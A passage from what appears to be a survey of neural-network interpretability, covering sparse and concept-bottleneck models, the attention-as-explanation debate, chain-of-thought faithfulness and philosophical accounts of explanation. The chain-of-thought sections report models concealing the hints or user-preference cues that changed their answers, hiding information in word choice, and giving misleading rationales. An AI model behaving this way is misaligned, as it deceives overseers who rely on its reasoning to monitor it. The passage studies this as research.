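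#### The cost of sparsity

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Making a model of a given size sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making it larger while keeping the same number of non-zero weights gives smaller circuits and better predictions. However, the OpenAI group had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and it expects sparse models never to match the most capable ones.

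They therefore also tried using a sparse model to study an ordinary one, training the sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between the internal states of the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other mark. The sparse model is a post-hoc tool here because they use it to explain a different network, although on its own it might count as an intrinsic design.

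### A language model with built-in concepts

Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, applied the idea of a concept bottleneck to a full-sized language model, Steerling-8B, which they described in August 2026. The model has 8 billion parameters and writes in blocks of 64 words or word fragments. Each block starts out blank, and the model fills in one blank at a time, choosing the one it is most confident about.

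Madsen and colleagues want people to be able to ask three questions about any output: which parts of the input mattered, which concepts were responsible, and which training texts resemble it. They call a model inherently interpretable for a given kind of explanation if its training produces models that meet five conditions:

1. The things named in the explanation take part in computing the output.
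2. The explanation correctly predicts what happens when somebody changes them.
3. The model has met changes of this kind in training.
4. The descriptions that people read are accurate.
5. The explanation accounts for at least a stated share of the output, and reports the remainder.

The first condition is close to the survey's criterion. The fourth excludes leakage, and the fifth deals with side channels. Coverage here is the share of an output that the explanation accounts for, whereas Merry and colleagues count the share of a model's parts. Madsen and colleagues say explicitly that a model can meet all five conditions without being understandable as a whole.

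#### Where the concepts come from

The concepts had names before the model was built. Madsen and colleagues had a language model tag 44 million short passages, which produced about 500 million tags. They grouped the tags into more than 33,000 concepts, had a language model name them, and trained another model to mark these concepts in 11 billion passages of training text.

They then tested whether the concepts made sense to people. Nine annotators saw lists of words typical of 100 concepts, without the concepts' names. They judged that 55 per cent of the lists they rated formed a recognisable concept and that 17 per cent did not. In a second test, on 34 concepts, eight people rated how well different names fitted the words. The machine-written names scored 3.98 out of 5 on average, against 3.50 for names written by other annotators and 2.72 for the names of similar concepts.

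This is good evidence that most of the names fit the texts, but it doesn't show that Steerling-8B uses each concept as its name suggests. To test that, Madsen and colleagues had a language model compare each concept's name with the words the concept makes Steerling-8B more likely to write. The average rating was about 3.8 out of 5.

#### Splitting up an output

Steerling-8B splits its internal state into three parts just before its output layer. The first is a weighted sum of named concepts, the second is a weighted sum of about 100,000 concepts that the model learned without labels, which Madsen and colleagues call unknown, and the third is the remainder. The output layer is linear, so the score for each possible next word is exactly the sum of the three parts' contributions. In the final version, at most 32 named and 128 unknown concepts contribute at a time.

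To limit leakage, the developers initially replaced the model's own concept scores with the correct labels, so that the output layer would learn from the labels. They gradually reduced these replacements until the model used only its own scores. The training also discouraged the unknown concepts from duplicating the named ones.

Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for 89 per cent of the output scores in the final model, but this figure includes the unknown concepts. If the named concepts contributed 3 points to a word's score, the unknown ones 4 and the remainder 1, the figure would be 88 per cent, although the named concepts would account for only 38 per cent. The unknown concepts work much like a side channel until someone works out their meaning. The developers also tried removing the remainder, which automatically raises the figure to 100 per cent, but they put it back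 because the model became much less capable.

#### The other two explanations

For the input, Madsen and colleagues use integrated gradients, with a blank as the neutral starting point. A blank is better than the zero used for the loan network in an earlier section, because an income of zero means poverty, not missing information. Blanks appeared throughout Steerling-8B's training, and the model learned to treat them as missing words. It was not trained on the mixtures of blank and word that the calculation uses between the two ends of the path, so the third condition holds only at those ends.

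The explanation from training data is the weakest of the three. Madsen and colleagues look for training passages similar to the output and don't claim that these passages caused it. Their definition calls for similarity measured by Steerling-8B's own encoder, but a different model produced the index of training passages, and an extra network maps Steerling-8B's internal state to that model's representations. They acknowledge that the similarity scores do not come from Steerling-8B's own computation. By the survey's criterion, this is a post-hoc explanation, even though it comes with the system.

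#### Steering by concept

If concepts control the output, strengthening one should steer the model. Madsen and colleagues tested this after the main training by adding a concept's direction to the model's internal state in several layers. This often worked, but about a third of the concepts never became active, however large the addition. The additions came before the point where the model scores its concepts, and the model had never learned to respond to them.

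They then trained the model to respond. On 72 random concepts, the average rating for how strongly the text expressed the chosen concept rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2, and for quality from 0.97 to 1.06. Asking for the concept in the prompt instead had scored lower on expression (0.91) but much higher on quality (1.59).

#### What it costs

The table compares Steerling-8B's average benchmark scores with those of open models of similar size, all released by early 2025. The two columns use different sets of benchmarks.

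| Model | Before instruction training | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not compared |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Steerling-8B scores about 11 per cent below the average of the other models before instruction training, and about 26 per cent below afterwards. The other models used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training and had different data, so the table can't show how much of the gap comes from the concepts.

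Madsen and colleagues made a better comparison by training smaller models with and without the concept module, over a thousandfold range of computation. They conclude that the module has a small, fixed effect on how performance improves with scale, and that the concepts become more accurate and better separated as models grow. However, the module makes up about 89 per cent of a model with 10 million parameters and only 4 per cent of Steerling-8B. Small models with concepts therefore do unusually badly, which exaggerates how quickly models with concepts improve with scale. The trend still predicted Steerling-8B's loss fairly closely, at 2.61 against an actual 2.72. But that prediction is for a model with concepts, and an otherwise identical 8-billion-parameter model without them would show more clearly how much the module worsens performance at full size.

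### What "intrinsic" describes

Researchers apply "intrinsic" to an architecture, a training method or a finished model. The survey classifies architectures, but an architecture alone does not make a model interpretable. For example, a concept bottleneck model with random weights has the same architecture as a trained one, but its score for "recent default" does not represent that concept.

Madsen and colleagues define intrinsic interpretability by what a training procedure produces. This is useful to a developer who is choosing a procedure, but training can fail to make a network interpretable, as leakage shows. Training isn't necessary either. Somebody chose the loan network's weights by hand, and the network would be just as readable if training had found the same nine numbers.

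The term therefore fits the finished model best, and the architecture and training are reasons to expect that people will be able to read it. But a concept bottleneck is intrinsically interpretable only together with its list of concept names, and only from the concepts onwards. If Guide Labs lost the list for Steerling-8B, the model would write the same text, but people would see more than 33,000 numbered scores and would have to work out their meanings through later analysis. People can follow the circuits in the weight-sparse models all the way from input to output, but the circuits come without names, so researchers have to supply them one circuit at a time.

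## Whether attention weights and written reasons explain a network's output

Few networks in everyday use have named concepts or mostly zero weights, but nearly all language models use attention, and many write out reasons for their answers. Gilpin and colleagues class networks of both kinds as explanation-producing because the explanation comes from the network itself. Researchers have since tested whether these explanations show how the network produced its output.

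### How attention weights arise

In the text classifiers that started the dispute, an encoder turns each word into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The attention layer gives each state a score, s, and converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

weight of word t = exp(s_t) / (exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + … + exp(s_T))

Here T is the number of words. The classifier multiplies each state by its weight, adds the results, and predicts from the sum.

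Suppose a review contains the words "a dull film" and their scores are 0, 2.08 and 0. The weights are then 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. If a developer highlights the words by weight, "dull" stands out, and most people would also pick it to explain a negative verdict. The weights are also part of the calculation, so they meet the path-to-output criterion from the previous section.

What the weights reveal depends on the encoder. The table reduces each hidden state to one number, with negative numbers for a bad review.

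| Encoder | "a" | "dull" | "film" | Total with most weight on "dull" | Total with most weight on "film" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats each word separately | 0 | −3 | 0 | −2.4 | −0.3 |
| Mixes in the surrounding words | −2.3 | −2.4 | −2.3 | −2.38 | −2.31 |

Moving the attention weight from "dull" to "film" nearly cancels the prediction with the first encoder but barely changes it with the second, because the second encoder's state for "film" already reflects that the film is dull.

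### The exchange of 2019

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) looked for this problem in trained networks. Their tasks included judging film reviews, sorting news articles and recognising diabetes from hospital notes. They mostly used an encoder that reads the text in both directions, so every hidden state can contain information from the whole text.

They compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient, which is how sensitive the prediction is to the word, and the change in the prediction when they left the word out. They used a correlation that is 1 if two measures rank the words identically and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. On a large set of film reviews, the correlation between attention and gradients averaged 0.37. On messages about hockey or baseball, it was 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. With a simpler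 encoder that treats words separately, the correlation for film reviews rose to about 0.65, as the "dull film" example suggests.

Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights and kept the rest of the network fixed. They shuffled the weights, and searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but changed the predicted probability by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the network put much of its attention on "waste". The search found weights that favoured "was" instead, and the prediction stayed the same. Very different weights often gave nearly the same prediction, although not for patients with diabetes, probably because a few words in their notes strongly indicate the disease. Jain and Wallace concluded that people should not use attention weights to highlight the words "responsible" for a prediction.

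Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but not the experiments with altered weights. A trained network calculates its attention weights from the text, but Jain and Wallace disconnected the part that does this and inserted new weights separately for each text. The average film review has 179 words, so there were 179 weights to adjust and only one output to preserve. The experiment did not show that any trained network would produce such weights.

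For a fairer test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete network to imitate the original's predictions while attending to different words across the whole dataset. On film reviews, the new network predicted as well as the original, although its attention differed by an average of 0.41 out of a possible 0.69. But the differences in attention were smaller than those Jain and Wallace had found for the same change in predictions.

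They also argued that a test needs a baseline. When they retrained the original network from eight random starting points, its attention weights on the notes of patients without diabetes varied widely, so finding very different weights for those patients proves little. On two news tasks, giving every word equal weight lowered the score by less than 0.01. The learned weights barely affected performance, so these tasks could not be used to settle whether attention explains the network's output.

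Finally, they tested whether the weights pick out useful words. They trained a simpler network that reads each word without its neighbours, and made it use weights from another network. The scores combine the share of positive cases that a network finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right. A perfect score is 1.

| Task | Original network | Simple network, equal weights | Simple network, original's weights | Simple network, imitator's weights |
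|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.938 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Sentences from film reviews | 0.831 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Full film reviews | 0.902 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple network on every task, while the imitator's weights usually helped much less or made it perform worse. This is good evidence that attention learns which words matter for the task, but weaker evidence about what the original network relied on. In the "dull film" example, the second encoder's weights correctly single out the most informative word, but the network would make the same prediction without those weights.

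Wiegreffe and Pinter describe attention as "an explanation; not the explanation", and say the answer depends on whether people want a plausible explanation or a faithful one. They agree with Jain and Wallace that alternative weights should worry anyone looking for a single faithful explanation, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest.

### Attention since 2019

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why attention should be used to find which words mattered when salience methods exist for that purpose. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) reviews the dispute and finds no definitive theoretical support for either side.

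Attention weights are harder to interpret in transformers than in earlier networks, because a transformer has many attention layers, each with several sets of weights, and other calculations between them. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) cites research showing that these layers mix information from different words, and that individual words quickly lose their identity as a result. A high weight on the position of "dull" in a late layer may therefore have little to do with the word "dull".

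According to *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), researchers have moved from displaying attention to testing whether it is causally reliable. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still calls the question contested and notes that most earlier studies used classifiers. It tests text-generating models more directly by shifting a model's attention, confirming the shift, and checking whether the behaviour changes in the predicted direction.

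Jain and Wallace were more hopeful about networks that select some words and discard the rest, such as the one by Lei and colleagues described earlier. The part that makes the prediction receives only the selected words. The discarded words can still influence the selection, so even this design does not fully explain the decision.

### From "because" sentences to written steps

The early systems that Gilpin and colleagues describe generate a "because" sentence after the decision, so the sentence cannot have contributed to it. Reasoning models write out steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer. These steps can affect the answer because a language model generates one word or fragment at a time, using everything it has already written as input for the next.

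Reasons that a network writes before its answer do not have to determine that answer, because the question is still part of the input. A lending model might be set to refuse an applicant because of their postcode, but write three sentences about debt before it writes "refuse". If it would have refused whatever those sentences contained, they did not cause the refusal.

In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) distinguish three ways written reasoning can be unfaithful, each of which calls for a different test.

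| Problem | What happens | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Rationalisation | The text justifies an answer that was already settled | Add a cue that changes the answer, and check whether the text mentions it |
| Scaffolding | The model needs to write the text to reach the answer, but the words do not describe the computation | Cut or alter the text, and check whether performance falls as expected |
| Hidden coding | The choice or order of words carries information that readers cannot see | Reword the text without changing its meaning, and check whether performance falls |

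### Slipping hints into questions

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues introduced the test with cues, adding misleading features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an expert. These features changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues applied the test to models trained to reason. They added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions and measured how often the written reasoning mentioned a hint that had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so detailed reasoning is not necessarily faithful.

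*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reviews these results and extends the test to 12 models with public weights. Young gave each model 498 questions, both without hints and with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. The hints made a model switch to the suggested answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 70 per cent of these cases. The rate ranged from 40 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had no clear relationship with model size.

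Young's second method first searched the reasoning for telltale words, such as "professor", and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three language models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 36% | 69% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 54% | 97% |
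| The question's data include an answer key | 70% | 60% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 78% | 81% |
| Somebody obtained this answer without authorisation | 79% | 88% |

The two methods differ most on the professor hint. The word search counts any mention of the professor, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 was asked to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A text that mentions the professor and then gives an unrelated argument for the same answer would pass only the word search. The choice of method and hints may also explain much of the difference between Young's 75 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and the 39 per cent that Chen and colleagues found. Young's hints were more explicit, and the model may have changed between the two studies.

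People who see only the final answer learn even less. In a rough keyword count, Young found signs of the hint in about 88 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 29 per cent of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero.

#### Cues that arrive less openly

A hint in the question is easy to notice, but models that work as agents also receive information from emails, documents and tools. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 models with public weights, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, on cues about the user's preferences. In one case, a model with evidence of the user's politics wrote about a county vote on resettling refugees. The evidence was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails, and it appeared either in the user's message or in the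 result of a tool call.

For answers that matched the preference, Gema and colleagues counted how often the model's reasoning included an explicit decision to tailor the answer. In every model, this was less common when the cue came from a tool than when the same wording came in a message. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap ranged from 0.08 for GLM 5.2 to 0.77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. It was also less common in every model when the model had to infer the preference from raw material. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap between tools and messages.

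Misunderstanding is unlikely to be the main reason, because in a separate test of 11 of the models, each identified the preference correctly more than 80 per cent of the time. However, some answers may have matched the preference by coincidence, since there were only two sides to choose from. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by including only cases in which the model took no firm position without the cue, but the figures still aren't exact rates of concealment.

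Unfaithful reasoning persists in the newest commercial models. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, suggest its reasoning is less faithful in some scenarios than an earlier model's. Anthropic's tests still find unfaithful reasoning in its models, although less in the more powerful ones.

### Testing whether the text causes the answer

Hint experiments show what the reasoning leaves out, but not whether the written text affects the answer. To test this, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut the reasoning off after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B on mathematics, logic and science problems, and kept only cases in which written reasoning had made a substantial difference.

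The final answer usually emerged suddenly. For gpt-oss-20b on one set of mathematics problems, the largest jump in confidence in that answer from a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the next largest. Scalena and colleagues call the sentence that produces the largest jump the commitment boundary. For gemma-4-26B, it often came 13 to 23 per cent of the way through the reasoning; for gpt-oss-20b, it came 43 to 68 per cent of the way through.

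They then altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on hard mathematics problems, either before or after the boundary.

| Share of numbers altered | Same answer after changes before the boundary | Same answer after changes after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The text before the boundary clearly affects the answer. The text after it has much less influence, although heavily corrupting it still changes more than a quarter of the answers. When the researchers removed this later text, the answer stayed the same, even though the text often appears to question or recheck the result.

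### Tasks that require written steps

The best argument for trusting written reasoning is that a transformer passes information in one direction through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can carry out in a single pass. If each layer could carry out one step, a model with 50 layers could not do a calculation of 200 sequential steps in one pass. It would have to write down intermediate results and read them back in. On hard enough tasks, the text must therefore carry part of the computation.

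This argument answers the objection that all written reasoning could be irrelevant to the output, and the experiments on text before the commitment boundary support it. It establishes that the text carries information, but that information may differ from what the words appear to mean. A model could use the text to support some other computation, or hide information in its choice of words. The lending model could also work through a long and necessary calculation about debt without mentioning that it had lowered the applicant's score because of their postcode.

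The argument also covers fewer tasks as models improve. Davies and Bearman cite OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra can complete far more tasks without any written reasoning. Researchers have also built models that reason in internal states instead of text, and the argument may not apply to them at all.

### Reasons that help people predict

Written reasons can be informative even if they leave much out. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps other language models predict its answer to a similar question. They used 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 7,000 pairs of questions on subjects such as heart disease and moral dilemmas.

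The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If an observer's accuracy rose from 70 to 79 per cent, for example, the score would be 0.09/0.30, or 30 per cent. The 18 models scored between 11 and 37 per cent. The models' own explanations also helped more than those from outside models that had given the same answer, even when the outside models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that the models have some access to information about themselves.

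However, between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations misled every observer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let a car hit four men or swerve into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men.

This experiment measures something close to what Gilpin et al. call completeness. An explanation can score well without describing the model's computation. For example, Rudin's race-based surrogate could predict the outputs of a model that does not use race.

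### An explanation's source and its faithfulness

An explanation's faithfulness can vary independently of its source. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) describes a model with 32 billion parameters that was trained to make choices as 100 different characters, then tested on whether its reports about those choices were faithful. At one point in training, the model scored 0.82 for its choices but only about 0.25 for the faithfulness of its reports. Later in the same training, the same network scored 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report on itself.

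An explanation from an outside method can also be more faithful than one from the network itself. LIME can recover the exact formula that the loan network applies near the refused applicant, while a sentence generated by the lender's own system could falsely give the applicant's postcode as the reason.

"Explanation-producing" therefore describes only where an explanation comes from. Attention weights and written steps are more plausibly intrinsic than a "because" sentence added afterwards, since changing them can change the output. But interpretations of them, such as that the word "dull" caused the verdict or that the applicant's debt caused the refusal, need separate tests.

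Even if a reasoning model's written steps were faithful, they would explain only part of how it reaches its output. The whole network computes each new word from the text so far, so a reader sees the intermediate results but not how the model got from one to the next. In a concept bottleneck, by contrast, people can see how the concept scores produce the decision.

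## Arguments over whether an ordinary network is explainable

Anyone who has a network's weights and an input can derive the output. In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) conclude that ordinary networks are already explainable. They argue that people who deny this confuse explaining a network with understanding the explanation.

Erasmus and colleagues are responding to a puzzle in debates about medical AI. Many people believe that more accurate systems are less explainable, and that nobody can judge whether an unexplainable system is trustworthy. If both beliefs are true, making a system more accurate makes its trustworthiness harder to judge. Erasmus and colleagues find this odd, because accuracy ought to count in a system's favour.

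### Four accounts of explanation

Philosophers of science have debated since the 1940s what makes something an explanation. Erasmus and colleagues use four of their accounts.

| Account | What an explanation does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deductive-nomological | Deduces the event from particular facts and at least one law | Magnets attract steel, and somebody put a magnet near a steel ball, so the ball moved |
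| Inductive-statistical | Uses a statistical law to show that the event was probable | A mutated BRCA1 gene makes breast cancer more likely, and this patient has the mutation |
| Causal-mechanical | Traces the causal processes behind the event and the points where they interact | Two sound waves, one the inverse of the other, meet and cancel out |
| New mechanist | Identifies the parts and activities that regularly produce the event, without gaps | Ribosomes and RNA molecules bind and move in sequence to build a protein |

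They apply all four to a network that sorts mammograms into four categories of breast density, from fatty to dense. Dense tissue is a risk factor for breast cancer. The network uses ResNet-18, which has 18 layers and about 11 million parameters. Its developers trained it on 41,479 mammograms and tested it on 8,977 others. It chose the same category as expert radiologists 77 per cent of the time in the test, and the figure was 90 per cent in a hospital.

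A deductive-nomological explanation of one result lists every weight, every connection, the value of every pixel and the rule that the network outputs the most probable category. The category "dense" follows from these by deduction. In the same way, the loan network's refusal of the applicant with an income of 0.95 and a debt of 0.65 follows from three formulas, a threshold and those two numbers.

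Erasmus and colleagues give a causal-mechanical explanation by describing the signals that pass between units and how each layer changes them. In a new mechanist explanation, the parts are the units and layers, and their activities are sending and receiving signals. This explanation starts with the image and ends with the category. It could also cover the electronics, but Erasmus and colleagues think it can stop at the units unless the hardware turns out to affect the classification.

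The inductive-statistical explanation uses facts about the network's training and the mammograms to explain why the network is accurate, but it does not explain why the network called one particular mammogram dense. Training alone cannot fully explain even the accuracy, because the same design agreed with radiologists much more often in the hospital than in the test.

### Why complexity makes no difference on this view

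Erasmus and colleagues defend what they call the indefeasibility thesis, that adding complexity to an explanation of something does not make the thing less explainable. If a law in a deduction is replaced with ten more detailed laws that jointly imply it, the conclusion still follows, so the longer argument is still a deductive-nomological explanation. Similarly, a mechanism is still a mechanism if it has a million parts. Adding the friction of the table and the starting distance of the magnet makes the account of the steel ball harder to follow, but the account still explains why the ball moved.

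The thesis is less convincing for statistical explanations. Hempel's account requires such an explanation to make the event highly probable, and new facts can lower that probability. Erasmus and colleagues reply that the explanation then becomes less successful but is still an explanation. Yet they say earlier that if the mutation made cancer less likely, it could not explain a patient's cancer.

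Erasmus and colleagues argue that complexity does prevent understanding, and that "you can explain things you cannot understand". To understand something, a person needs an explanation and must also grasp it, which depends on the person as well as the explanation. They cite the philosopher de Regt's test, under which a scientist finds a theory intelligible if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. Anyone who knows the loan network's two rules can see at once that extra debt hurts an applicant more once debt passes 0.5, but nobody could draw such a conclusion by looking through 11 million weights.

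#### The printout again

Erasmus and colleagues' deductive explanation of a mammogram is almost the same as the printout that Gilpin and colleagues call a perfectly complete explanation. Both groups accept that such an explanation exists for any network whose weights are available, and that it is useless to most people. Erasmus and colleagues would still call the network explainable, whereas Gilpin and colleagues would also require a description that people can understand.

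The thesis does give a reason to count the printout as an explanation, which is that the output follows from it. But it also makes "explainable" useless for telling networks apart, since the word applies equally to the loan network and Kimi K3. Some philosophers hold a different view, that explanations are physical things in the world, whether or not anybody has described them. Networks would then be explainable simply because they exist, and Erasmus and colleagues object that this has little to do with what people want when they ask for explainable AI. A similar objection applies to the printout, since most of those people do not want a list of 11 million weights.

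### Interpretation as a step between explanations

Erasmus and colleagues define interpretation as turning one explanation into another that is more understandable. A model is interpretable if somebody can do this with an explanation of it. They classify interpretations in three ways:

- **Total or partial.** A partial interpretation keeps some of the original explanation, usually the thing explained, and replaces the rest. A total one changes every part. For instance, if an explanation of the mammogram network refers throughout to a variable "v", somebody might find out that v stands for white tissue on the image and rewrite the whole explanation in those terms.
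- **Local or global.** A local interpretation explains only some of the cases that the original covered. If a network computes the absolute value of a number, "it returns the number unchanged" is a correct explanation for positive numbers.
- **By approximation or by isomorphism.** An approximation gives similar outputs to the original. An isomorphic model has the same structure in a more familiar form.

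For the loan network, the single rule is a global approximation, and the formula that LIME finds near the refused applicant is local.

Erasmus and colleagues use decision trees to illustrate a limit of approximation. A large enough tree can approximate a network as closely as desired, but trees that closely match useful networks tend to be very large. A nearly perfect match no longer simplifies the network, and its only advantage is that people may be more used to reading trees.

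On this definition, a network becomes interpretable when a method such as LIME produces a better explanation of it. People can understand an intrinsically interpretable model without such a method. Erasmus and colleagues therefore don't claim that ordinary networks are intrinsically interpretable. They want developers to keep complex networks and add methods for interpreting them.

### Explanation as unification

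Prasetya (2022), in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, accepts the thesis for all four accounts but adds a fifth, from the philosopher Philip Kitcher, on which the thesis fails. Kitcher held that science explains by deriving many different facts from a few patterns of argument. Newton's laws, for example, yield the orbits of planets, the tides and the path of a thrown ball, with only the masses, positions and speeds changed.

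A set of patterns unifies better if it covers a wider range of facts and contains fewer kinds of premise, so complexity now matters. The patterns must also restrict what can fill their blanks, since otherwise "if A then B; A; therefore B" would explain almost everything.

Prasetya applies this test to the mammogram network. The network is strict enough, because each blank in its first layer accepts only the value of a particular pixel. But it covers a narrow range of facts, since it only classifies images of breast tissue, and the derivation needs a separate premise for every weight. Joining all the weights into one sentence wouldn't really reduce the number of premises. The loan network would need fewer premises but cover no wider a range of facts, so being easy to read doesn't guarantee a unifying explanation.

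In their reply, *Interpretability and Unification*, Erasmus and Brunet (2022) concede that a list of weights can make a set of explanations less unified. They argue that its members are still explanations, because Kitcher's derivations are deductive arguments and Prasetya accepts that complexity does not defeat deductive arguments. A unificationist could object that a valid deduction is not enough, since on Kitcher's account a derivation is acceptable because of the set it belongs to. If every set with some small degree of unification qualified, the account would exclude very little.

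Erasmus and Brunet also argue that unification is a property of theories, and that AI research has some unifying theories. Researchers train many different networks by the same procedure, and they can use the ResNet-18 design both to sort photographs into 1,000 categories and to classify mammograms. This is true, but it doesn't explain why the network put one particular mammogram in the dense category, because the training procedure was the same for the mammograms it classified as fatty.

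The two sides end up with similar views. Erasmus and Brunet accept Prasetya's suggestion that people should ask in what sense AI systems are explainable, rather than whether they are.

### Whether weights can serve as laws

In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez rejects the thesis for deep networks, even on the original four accounts. Páez considers it trivial if an explanation is whatever produces an output, whether or not anyone knows what that is, and false if an explanation is a true description that somebody can give.

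The main target is the deductive-nomological explanation, which needs a law. Hempel required laws to be general, and ruled out statements that merely summarise a finite number of particular facts. Páez argues that a description of a trained network is such a summary, because it lists the weights of one artefact built for one purpose from one set of data.

This is true of the list of weights but not of the function they define. "The weight of h1 in the score is 2" is a particular fact about the loan network. The statement "For any income and debt, the network approves the loan exactly when 2·h1 − h2 is above 0.5" covers an unlimited number of possible applicants, including those who never apply, and implies what would have happened if the refused applicant had owed less. In these respects it resembles a law, but unlike a law of nature, it concerns a single network and would stop being true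 if somebody retrained it.

The deduction can also treat the weights as particular facts, like the applicant's income and debt, rather than as laws. The general premises are then the rules of arithmetic and the definition of a network, and the output still follows. But these premises are mathematical, and Hempel had laws of nature in mind. Both arrangements contain the same information about the network, so choosing between them would not help anybody predict or change a decision.

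#### Whether anybody can know the weights

Páez also makes the more factual objection that nobody can verify the weights in a network's hidden layers, so nobody can know that a description of them is true. The evidence is that many different settings of the weights can give equivalent networks. For example, swapping h1 and h2 in the loan network, along with their weights, would leave every decision the same.

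That shows only that people cannot work out the weights from the network's behaviour. Anyone who has the file in which the network is stored can read them there. Kästner and Crook's *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* lists complete knowledge of the weights as one of the advantages of studying networks instead of brains. Páez's objection is mistaken for a model such as Kimi K3, whose weights are public. It does hold for people outside a company that keeps its weights secret, but because of the secrecy rather than the network's complexity.

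Páez argues more convincingly that people who can see all the weights still cannot relate them to the original inputs, because the effect of each input depends on the others. Erasmus and colleagues would agree, but would call this a failure to understand the explanation.

#### What is being explained

The four accounts were mostly designed to explain single events. Páez points out that they therefore leave out global explanations, which explain the whole function a network computes. Hempel and Oppenheim, who introduced the deductive-nomological account in 1948, admitted that they could not say how to explain a law, and Páez thinks philosophers have made little progress since.

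Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, separates such questions by labelling each explanation with the part of machine learning it explains and the parts it uses to do so. A salience map uses a trained model to explain one output. A theory of why deep networks work well on new data uses the model and its training procedure to explain the function that results. Räz also notes that philosophers have never agreed on a single theory of explanation, so an argument that networks fit four accounts could not settle for all of them whether networks are explainable.

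The labels have a practical use. Räz argues that explaining an applicant's result may require describing how the network works inside, even if the applicant didn't ask about that. He is replying to a common assumption that applicants have no interest in the network's workings because they only want to know about their own result.

### Causes or mathematics

Páez regards talk of causes in a network as an analogy. Salmon's causal-mechanical account concerns physical processes, such as collisions between particles, whereas a network passes numbers from one calculation to the next. Physical causes do operate in the chips that run the network, but different components may carry out the calculation each time.

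Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, agrees that the explanations are not causal but still thinks networks can be explained. A network is a mathematical function and a piece of software, and the same software can run on different machines. Buijsman therefore compares explanations of networks to explanations in mathematics. The output still depends on the input, in that a different input could have given a different output. For instance, the refused applicant would have got the loan with a slightly smaller debt.

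This creates a problem because mathematical dependence often runs both ways. Given an income of 0.95 and a score of 0.45, anyone can work out that the applicant's debt is 0.65, but the score is not the reason the applicant owes that much. Buijsman answers that any machine running the network has to process the input before it reaches the output. Changing the input changes what comes later, while overwriting the output leaves the input as it was.

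Other explanations do not depend on the order of steps. Buijsman discusses a theorem about fairness between groups. Suppose 20 per cent of women and 10 per cent of men carry a disease, and a network catches 90 per cent of carriers and clears 90 per cent of non-carriers in both groups. It will flag 26 per cent of women but only 18 per cent of men. Because the disease rates differ, a network with the same error rates in both groups can flag the groups equally often only if it flags carriers and non-carriers at the same rate, which would make it useless. The theorem explains the gap without referring to the network's weights, and it applies even to a network with a trillion parameters.

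For most purposes, it makes little difference whether these explanations are causal. Buijsman accepts that people can find out how a network would respond to another input by running it, provided that the code has no bugs and the hardware works. The distinction matters when something breaks. If a faulty chip changed a number and the lender refused a loan as a result, the explanation would be physical, and the mathematics of the network could not provide it.

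### Understanding as an ability

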